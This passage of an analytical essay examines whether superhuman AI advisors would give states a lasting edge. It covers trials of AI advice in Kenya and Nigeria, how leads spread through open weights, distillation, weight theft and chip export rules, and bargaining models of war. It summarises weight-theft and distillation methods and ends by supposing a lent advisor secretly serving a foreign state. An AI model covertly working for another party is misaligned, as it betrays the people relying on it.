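In war, the equivalent of good use is how troops actually fight, which Stephen Biddle calls "force employment". His *Military Power* (2004) argues that since 1918 success in land battles has depended heavily on cover, dispersion and close coordination between different kinds of unit. In spring 1918 German troops broke through Allied lines with roughly the same technology as the defenders. In July 1944 the British failed to break through at Caen despite a large advantage in tanks and control of the air. In Biddle's simulations of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf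 War, American losses rise sharply when the Iraqi side avoids the mistakes it made in the real battle.

An advisor could explain these methods to any army, but they have been in the manuals for a century and many armies still cannot carry them out. Even a brilliant plan would be of little use to an army that cannot execute it. The methods take years of training and depend on junior officers using their initiative, which some governments regard as a threat.

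In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay apply the economic principle that when one input to a product gets cheaper, demand for the other inputs tends to rise. A decision requires data, a prediction, a judgement about what is worth having, and an action. If AI makes predictions cheap, good data and judgement become more valuable. Norland might pay a few dollars for an AI's estimate that the chance of a closure is 20 per cent, but its cabinet would still have to decide how much to spend to avoid the deaths that a fuel shortage might cause.

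Goldfarb and Lindsay support this with reasoning and military examples rather than measurements. They also treat AI mainly as a source of predictions, but a superhuman strategic advisor would recommend actions too, and so supply some of the judgement. The strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith agrees in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) that judgement matters more as machine intelligence becomes abundant, but leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise it.

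### Experiments with AI advice

A field experiment in Kenya tested how similar AI advice affects people with good and poor judgement. From May to November 2023, researchers gave half of 640 small business owners an assistant based on GPT-4 on WhatsApp, and the other half an online training guide. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the average effect on revenue and profit was close to zero. Owners whose businesses had been in the top half before the experiment did about 15 per cent better with the assistant, while those in the bottom half did almost 10 per cent worse.

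The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices or advertise more, which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough new business. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their situation. One car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and another business found a power source for blackouts.

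*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* says only that high performers "may have benefited". The difference between high and low performers is better established than the benefit to high performers. This difference suggests that an advisor could widen the gap between well-run and badly run states, and could even harm the badly run ones. A superhuman advisor would presumably give fewer bad suggestions, so it would matter less which ones people chose.

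Newer medical trials help distinguish bad advice from bad use of advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patient visits at two clinics in Nigeria in 2025. Health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from an AI model, and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and said the feedback was helpful. Doctors who examined the same patients without knowing which plan was which saw little or no improvement.

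The AI's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of all its recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Academic reviewers who saw only the written notes rated the AI-assisted plans more highly. A minister who judges a policy paper by how well it reads could make the same mistake.

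In a larger Kenyan trial, the advice was mostly sound, but clinicians often did not follow it fully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI that checked their notes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and judged 92 per cent of them entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed 19.5 per cent fully and 57.3 per cent partly. The experts considered 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts unjustified.

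Treatment plans improved, but the rate of treatment failure did not change significantly. Treatment failed for only about 2 per cent of patients in either group, so there was little room for improvement, and the results do not rule out a modest benefit. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), and current models are considerably more capable. A current model would help with the 8 per cent of alerts that were neutral or poor, but not necessarily with clinicians who disregard the good ones.

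The design of a tool can make people more likely to use its advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same clinics had to rebuild their tool. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, which they did in about 60 per cent of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. The second version ran in the background and made them acknowledge serious warnings before continuing. In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with this version made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The effect grew after managers began actively encouraging its use. Staff of the clinics and OpenAI ran the study and had an interest in the tool's success, but independent doctors rated the errors.

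*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026), however, used business data from November and December 2026 to study a Chinese shopping platform that built AI into its sellers' software. Adopting it raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the smallest firms gained most in proportion. The study compared similar firms and was not a randomised trial, so some of the gain may reflect which sellers chose to adopt.

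This result may be consistent with the one from Kenya, because the Chinese system wrote product descriptions, edited images and helped with customer service, so a seller could benefit without being good at choosing between suggestions. Weak organisations may therefore gain more from AI that does some of the work than from AI that only advises. For Norland, an AI that processed import licences might be worth more than one that recommended a better grain quota.

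Older organisations may also gain less from AI, as Horowitz's theory predicts. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes bank data on 124,000 small businesses. Regular AI users took in about $47,000 more in their first year, but firms at least eight years old gained nothing. Almost every foreign ministry is much older than that, though the figures may partly reflect the kind of firm that takes up AI.

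### Advice on removing the obstacles

A superhuman advisor could help a government overcome limits such as slow ports or a doubtful cabinet by advising on logistics, reform and which plans that government can carry out. Suppose Norland's advisor devises a new unloading schedule and a rationing plan that would raise the share of the loss averted from 50 to 70 per cent. With the 80 per cent forecaster, that would save another $1.28 billion a year before the cost of the changes. The better forecaster gains only $0.78 billion, so the advisor's most valuable contribution might be its advice on logistics.

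*Mapping AI into Production* offers some evidence that advice of this kind works. In an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, researchers showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the control group, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They were given information about how to organise work, which is what is missing according to the argument from state capacity.

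However, the largest gains went to the most successful startups, and a founder can reorganise the whole company in a week. A minister reorganising a customs service may need a new law, a budget and the consent of a trade union. Advice on reform also has to pass through the same officials as other advice. If the farm ministry stalled Norland's grain quota, it would probably stall a plan to reduce its own powers.

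An advisor could sometimes work around such obstacles. It could suggest a concession that the trade ministry can grant alone, or a smaller precaution that a doubtful leader might accept. Israel, for instance, could have called up some of its reserves in September 1973 at a fraction of the cost of full mobilisation. An advisor could also ask leaders in advance what evidence would change their minds, and remind them when it appeared. That might have worked on Meir's cabinet, but it seems very unlikely that it would have worked on Stalin.

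Other obstacles take time to overcome even when everyone knows what to do. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, but it delivered about half of them by the deadline. Its governments already knew that Ukraine needed shells. A very good advisor might have found spare machine tools or a quicker way to get explosives, but new factories would still have taken years to build.

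Allies have their own interests and voters. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 but did not become a member until March 2024, mainly because Turkey and Hungary delayed their approval. An advisor might have worked out sooner what each of them wanted, but Sweden would still have needed their consent.

Governments also need consent at home. In August 2013, Britain's intelligence chiefs judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. Prime Minister David Cameron believed them and wanted to join military action, but Parliament voted against it by 285 to 272. The Iraq war had made many members wary of intelligence claims, and a better analysis of the evidence from Syria would not quickly have restored their trust.

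These obstacles reduce an advisor's value more when its owner's lead is short. Norland could make Sudria a better tariff offer within a week of receiving the advice. But widening its own ports might take four years, and by then Sudria could have an equally good advisor.

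## How fast a lead in AI advice passes to rival states

A lead in AI models becomes a lead in advice only when a government's decision-makers use the models. The effective lead is the time between one government's first routine use of an advisor of a given quality and its rival's:

effective lead = rival's model lag + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

The model lag is the time between the leader obtaining a model and the rival obtaining an equally good one. Fielding time is how long decision-makers take to start using a model routinely once it exists.

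Suppose a company in Norland finishes a model in January. Norland's security checks, contracts and staff training take 12 months, so its ministers start using the model the next January. Sudria obtains an equally good model in August, seven months after Norland, and takes four months to put it into use, so its ministers start using it in December. Norland's effective lead is 7 + 4 − 12 = −1 month, which means Sudria overtakes Norland despite having weaker AI companies.

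The table shows Norland's effective lead in months for other values, with Sudria's fielding time still at four months.

| Sudria's model lag | Norland fields in 4 months | Norland fields in 8 months | Norland fields in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| 7 months | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| 14 months | 14 | 10 | 6 |

Norland gains as much by cutting eight months from its fielding time as by delaying Sudria's engineers by eight months, and it has much more control over its own officials than over those engineers.

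American diplomats have been in a position like Norland's. When the State Department moved its chatbot to GPT-4.1 in March 2026, the model was 11 months old. It scores 137.6 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January for anyone to download, scores 148.2. A foreign ministry that installed Kimi in February would have had a better model than the State Department, although American companies were by then selling models that scored above 157.

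There is little public evidence about how long China's government takes to deploy a model, so any estimate of America's effective lead is partly a guess.

### Open-weight models

The model lag depends on the fastest route open to the rival. One of the easiest routes is to download an open-weight model. These models are usually free, so a state needs only the computers to run one and people who can install it. Once a company has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Norland could forbid its own companies to publish weights, but companies elsewhere could still release theirs.

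Researchers have used several methods to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to match scores that the best proprietary models had already reached. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's results since 2025.

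| Comparison | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models overall, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (American), 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
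| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The lag on private benchmarks is probably the better guide to the lag on strategic advice. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, and a question about how much Sudria's cabinet will concede is unlikely to resemble any of those. Nobody seems to have measured the lag on strategic advice directly. If it is closer to eight months than to three, the leading state keeps a useful advantage if it deploys its models quickly, but little or none if it takes a year.

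Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The measured lag depends partly on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models in jumps, so the laggard's score rarely matches an earlier frontier score exactly. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older. Kimi was therefore five or eight months behind, depending on which model it is compared with. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines.

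A small difference in score can represent a large difference in ability, so comparing scores instead of dates can make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, which it describes as near parity. On Epoch AI's index, open models trailed by eight points in early 2026. That was only about 5 per cent of the leaders' scores, but it is also the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

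### Commercial access and distillation

An ally or a neutral state can buy access to the models that Norland's companies sell. Its model lag is then zero, and it may be able to start using them within days, but it depends on the supplier. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Depending on the contract, a supplier might also be able to read the state's questions, and those from a foreign ministry can reveal as much as its diplomatic cables.

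A hostile state could buy the same access through a front company. Norland therefore has an advantage in AI advice over a determined rival only if its government's advisor is better than the models its companies sell to the public, or if its officials use the same models better than the rival's officials do.

Engineers can also use commercial access to copy a model. In distillation, they send a stronger model a great many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still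 trying to distil OpenAI's models.

The answers are cheap compared with the research behind them. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that companies charge for) and the price were $15 per million tokens, all 16 million would cost about $480,000.

AI companies defend themselves by closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. These defences may be working. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but the model was late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

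Distillation copies strategic skill less well than mathematical skill. Engineers who distil mathematical ability can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, but nobody can quickly check whether advice on a treaty was right, so the copy would learn from bad advice as well as good. It would also learn mostly about the kinds of question its makers thought to ask. If Norland's government runs its advisor on a closed network, Sudria cannot question it and could distil only the public version, which would lack whatever Norland had added from secret files.

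### Theft of weights and methods

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the planned size of GLM-5.5, takes up about 3 terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in about seven hours. A company that limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed would lengthen the theft to about four weeks and have a much better chance of noticing it.

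RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It sets out five levels of security, and a company would need the highest to withstand a determined operation by one of the most capable states. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who have access to them. These measures make research slower and less convenient, so a company in a commercial race has a reason to delay them.

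Weights have already leaked from less guarded systems. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Other known cases involve methods and designs. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and took details of its technology, but did not reach the systems holding its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with Chinese companies.

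Hacking is also getting cheaper for states without strong AI companies. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A state could use a model half a year behind the leading ones to help steal a leading model.

Stolen weights go out of date as the leader trains new models, but stolen methods can help a rival improve its own models. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson measured the long-run effect of stealing industrial knowledge. They used the East German foreign intelligence service's records of the information its informants supplied from 1970 to 1989. For each industry, they compared the flow of information with later changes in the productivity gap between West and East Germany, which is the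 difference in output from the same labour and capital.

East German industries that received more stolen information caught up more with West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the average gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, and industries already close to the West German level gained the most. After two decades of systematic theft, the East German economy was still far behind.

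East Germany's use of stolen industrial designs suggests that stolen AI methods would help China, which has strong AI companies, more than a state with none. The gain may come faster with AI, because an East German factory still had to build the machine from a stolen design, while engineers can test a stolen training method as soon as they have the chips. The East German case also suggests that guarding a few important secrets well could prevent much of the loss.

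### Rediscovery

A rival may also find the same methods independently. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before it answered and did much better on hard problems than earlier models. The release showed other developers that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Developers of open models copied the general idea behind o1-preview sooner than they matched its performance. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that 11 months after o1-preview's release, no open model had caught up with it on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Open models have since passed it, but the delay shows that the date of a rival's first imitation can understate how long a lead lasts.

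Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs or move abroad. According to Segal, China trains close to 50 per cent of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. The main defence is secrecy, which the leading companies take seriously. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

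### Chips and the rule of November 2026

A rival with the right methods still needs computing power to train and run a model. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China 15 per cent, according to Segal. American export controls are meant to preserve this lead, but Chinese companies got round them by renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

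A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, describes its purpose as preventing companies from using remote access to evade the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries.
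- Data centres that already provided such compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned customers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, counts for about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across them.

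The same rule formally removed an export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. American policy therefore relies more on controls on chips than on models.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute. Longer intervals increase the average lag even if each new model is no further behind when it comes out. Suppose each Sudrian release matches the level that Norland's companies had reached four months earlier. With releases every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next release and averages seven. With releases every 12 months, it grows to 16 and averages ten. Other companies' releases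 would fill some of the gaps, but the rule affects those companies too. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the US government and American AI companies as clamping down at the same time.

A chip shortage is probably less of an obstacle to running an advisor than to training one. Pruet and colleagues note that a model can solve many problems only if it has enough compute to reason about them at length, so two states with the same model may get advice of different quality. But advising one cabinet does not take much compute. Alexander's forecast about colds cost $8, and at that price Sudria could commission 10,000 forecasts a day for $80,000. Even 760 H100s could run 47 copies of a model that needs 16 chips, and each copy can answer several questions at once. The shortage would matter more if Sudria wanted an advisor for every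 official, or thousands of agents simulating each negotiation.

### Whether algorithms matter more than chips

Chip controls are less useful if progress comes mainly from better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

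Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises some of his evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked.

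Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, but only about seven months to carry out the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5 took. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as high as GPT-5, which had come out six months earlier and used about 11 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's more speculative estimate. A company could therefore stay below the new American limit and still train a model of Kimi's size, though it would need more chips for the experiments that come before a successful training run.

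backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, drew the conclusion that limits on compute may already be too weak to slow the spread of dangerous AI. In a reply, another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

Algorithms leak more easily than chips, because a researcher can pass on an idea in conversation. But much of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data, which is harder to copy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments covered only the first stage of training and used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so the proportions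 may differ for frontier models. If they are similar, a rival would need to copy large private datasets as well as ideas. It would probably also need the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to remarks by co-founder Sam McCandlish in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He admitted that he could not see other companies' figures. If he is right, at least some training methods have stayed secret long enough to give a company an advantage.

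Chinese companies provide mixed evidence on whether better algorithms can replace chips. Moonshot expects its release interval to double, which suggests they cannot. But when Z.AI's 3-trillion-parameter model was delayed, it responded by releasing GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size. Chip controls seem likely to add months to a rival's lag, and better methods seem likely to recover some of that time.

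### Secret data and unreleased models

If an advisor relies on secret information, as Unit 8200's tool does, a rival that obtains the same model does not obtain the same advisor. But Sudria has secret files too, so this protects Norland's lead only to the extent that Norland's files are better. An advisor that uses secret data also takes longer to field, since even StateChat, which handles nothing classified, needed about a year of security work.

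Public rankings may understate the gap between models, because companies withhold their best ones from the public for a time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations. The model scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's own version of the capability index than the company's best model of two months earlier. That is as large as the average gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's public index, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

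An unreleased model gives a government no advantage unless the government can use it. Suppose Norland's companies hold each model back for four months, and Norland's ministers get it 12 months after its public release. Sudria's models are then 11 months behind Norland's, instead of the seven that public rankings show. But Norland's ministers get each model 16 months after it is built, while Sudria takes four months to field its own, so Norland's effective lead is still 11 + 4 − 16 = −1 month. If the companies gave the government each model as soon as it was ready and ministers were using it 12 months later, the lead would become three months.

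Such early access depends on good relations between a government and its AI companies, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that these can break down. A state that controls its companies more tightly, as China does, may find early access easier to arrange. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be either larger or smaller than the rankings suggest.

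## What happens between rivals when only one has the advisor

Even a lead of a few months is long enough for a crisis. During that lead, the better-advised state may demand more, and its rival must decide whether to concede, stall or fight. Most modern analysis of this choice builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which asks why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and they could instead divide whatever they are fighting over.

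### The bargaining range

Suppose Norland and Sudria both claim a canal whose future tolls are worth $100 billion. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and a war would cost each side $10 billion. Fighting is therefore worth, on average, $40 billion to each side (half of 100, minus 10).

Norland prefers any share above $40 billion to a war. Sudria also wants more than $40 billion, so it will let Norland have anything up to $60 billion. Both sides prefer any split that gives Norland between $40 billion and $60 billion to fighting. This set of settlements is called the bargaining range. If p is Norland's chance of winning, the range in billions of dollars runs from:

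100p − Norland's cost of war, to 100p + Sudria's cost of war

The range of deals that both states prefer to war is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together. Such a deal exists as long as the states agree on each side's chance of winning, can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling. Fearon concluded that rational states fight for one of two main reasons. One is private information, which is something one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. The other is a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use that strength later. Either problem could arise when only one state has a superhuman advisor.

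### A secret advantage

Suppose Norland acquires an advisor that improves its war plans, and Sudria does not know about it. Sudria still thinks the odds are even, so it will concede no more than $60 billion.

| Norland's true odds of winning | Least Norland will accept | Most Sudria will concede | Deals both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 billion | $60 billion | $40–60 billion |
| 60% | $50 billion | $60 billion | $50–60 billion |
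| 75% | $65 billion | $60 billion | None |

Bargaining is bound to fail once the advisor raises Norland's odds above 70 per cent, because the hidden improvement is then worth more than the $20 billion the two sides would save by not fighting.

War can also break out when Sudria suspects the truth. Suppose Sudria can make one final offer and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Norland has an advisor and so a 75 per cent chance of winning. Offering $65 billion would satisfy Norland either way and leave Sudria with $35 billion. Offering $40 billion would leave Sudria with $60 billion if Norland has no advisor, but if Norland has one, it will fight and Sudria can expect only $15 billion. The low offer is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 15 = $46.5 billion on average, so Sudria chooses it and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. It would make the higher offer only if it thought the chance of an advisor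 was above about 56 per cent.

Norland could try to avoid the war by telling Sudria about its advisor. But a state without one would make the same claim if doing so won concessions, so Sudria has little reason to believe Norland. Proving the claim might also destroy the advantage, as it would have for Japan in 1904.

Before the Russo-Japanese War, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon attributes much of this difference to private information. Japan's far superior intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and Japan knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia refused them because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Russia would have dismissed a boast about Japanese strength,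 and a detailed explanation would have given away Japan's plan.

When only one state has an AI advisor, sharing the facts might not be enough to make rivals agree about who would win a war. Fearon assumes that fully rational states with the same information would agree about the odds, and he treats differences in their ability to handle complexity as a separate problem, which an advisor would create. Norland could hand over every fact it had, and Sudria's generals might still not see why the plan would work. They are also unlikely to infer it from Norland's behaviour. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's refusal to back down as a sign that their own side was less likely to win a war.

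An advisor that improved Norland's knowledge of Sudria, rather than its war plans, could make war less likely. Suppose the odds are even, and Norland makes the demand. It thinks a war is equally likely to cost Sudria $10 billion or $35 billion. Sudria will accept a demand for $60 billion either way, but will accept $85 billion only if its costs are high. If it refuses, Norland can expect $40 billion from war. The larger demand is therefore worth (85 + 40) / 2 = $62.5 billion on average, more than the certain $60 billion, so Norland makes it and runs a 50 per cent risk of war. An advisor that could work out Sudria's costs would tell Norland which demand to make, which would avoid war and raise Norland's average gain to $72.5 billion. Sudria would be no worse off, because the settlement would give it what it could have expected from fighting.

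### Preventive war

The commitment problem can cause a war even if neither state has any secrets. Suppose the two states are equally likely to win a war today, but both know that Norland's new advisor will raise its chance of winning to 75 per cent next year. Sudria can expect $40 billion if it fights now. If it waits, Norland will refuse anything below $65 billion, which leaves Sudria at most $35 billion.

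A war now would be costly for Norland too, so it would like to promise not to use its new strength, but no court can enforce such a promise. Sudria therefore does better to fight now whenever the expected shift in the odds is worth more than the total cost of the war. Here the shift is worth $25 billion and the war costs $20 billion. As Fearon explains, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, so Sudria can have reason to fight even if it doesn't expect Norland to attack. Germany's leaders had a similar fear of Russia's growing army in 1914, though Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself.

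Norland could pay Sudria to wait, but whether it can pay enough depends on how fast the odds change. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different causes of war. Suppose the canal earns $5 billion a year and both states value next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's, which makes all the future tolls worth $100 billion today. If the odds jump next year, the most Norland can credibly offer is all of this year's tolls and a $35 billion share afterwards. That is worth 5 + 0.95 × 35 ≈ $38 billion today, so Sudria still prefers to fight. If Norland's odds instead rise by five points a year for five years, it can give Sudria all the tolls for those years. The whole offer is then worth almost $50 billion, so Sudria does better to accept it.

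A short lead gives Norland a motive to attack, or at least to insist on a permanent settlement while it is ahead. If Norland has a 75 per cent chance of winning a war now but expects that to fall back to 50 per cent when Sudria gets its own advisor, it can expect $65 billion from fighting today and at most $60 billion from bargaining later.

### How well the model fits an advisor

A 25-point change in the odds is a lot to expect from advice alone. A war between major powers would also cost far more than the one in the canal example. If the war cost each side $50 billion, the total would equal the value of the canal, and no change in the odds could justify a preventive war. A nuclear-armed state would therefore need a much stronger reason to attack, such as fear for its survival. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about whether advanced AI would provoke preventive conflict.

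That fear could be mistaken and still cause a war. Sudria can count Norland's warships, but Pruet and colleagues point out that a rival may not be able to see advances made inside a small data centre. If Sudria believes an advisor will raise Norland's odds to 75 per cent when it will only raise them to 55, attacking looks as attractive as it would if the belief were true. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

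If Sudria overestimated Norland's advisor, Norland would find it hard to correct the mistake. Sudria could not take modest results as proof that the advisor was weak, because Norland might be hiding what it could do, as the Allies did when they sometimes chose not to act on Enigma decrypts in order to protect the source. Norland could prove the advisor's skill without revealing its war plans by publishing forecasts and letting others score them. But Sudria would also learn from a strong record that the balance was about to shift, which would replace a problem of private information with a commitment problem.

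Pruet and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how quickly AI's benefits arrive. They imagine a state that is permanently behind its rival and must decide whether to attack the rival's AI programme. If the benefits come gradually, the weaker state would lose by attacking and could tolerate waiting. If AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker state has a much stronger reason to attack. A state that believes it has time to respond is also less likely to act in haste.

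The advantage from better advice seems more likely to grow gradually than suddenly. More accurate forecasts bring diminishing returns for many decisions, and because governments are unpredictable, the gains from planning further ahead come less suddenly. But AI forecasters nearly caught up with professionals within a year, which is quick compared with government adoption, since a government can take that long to approve a chatbot.

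### What the weaker state can do

Sudria could refuse to negotiate with a better-advised opponent. This works if Sudria can accept the status quo, as it can with its tariff on machine tools. It works less well for the canal, because Norland might respond by fighting. Sudria would also lose any deal that would have benefited both sides.

Delay is more promising if Sudria expects to have its own advisor soon. It could offer to share the canal's tolls under a one-year agreement and renegotiate when it is better prepared. Norland would probably see that Sudria was trying to gain time and set a deadline.

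Concealment can be valuable too. Suppose Norland thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that war would cost Sudria $35 billion. Demanding $85 billion then has an expected value of 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 40 = $58 billion, so Norland makes the safe demand of $60 billion instead. If Sudria's costs really are high, keeping them secret saves it $25 billion.

But hiding intentions can lead to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans against Serbia and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. Fearon suggests that, as a result, Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

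Sudria might also buy an advisor or borrow one from a friendly state, and even Norland could have a reason to lend one. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. If lending Sudria a weaker advisor reduced the expected rise in Norland's odds from 25 points to 15, the shift would be worth less than the $20 billion cost of war. Norland would avoid an attack and keep more than half of its advantage. Software is easier to share than a province, but Sudria would have to trust that the borrowed advisor was not secretly working for Norland.

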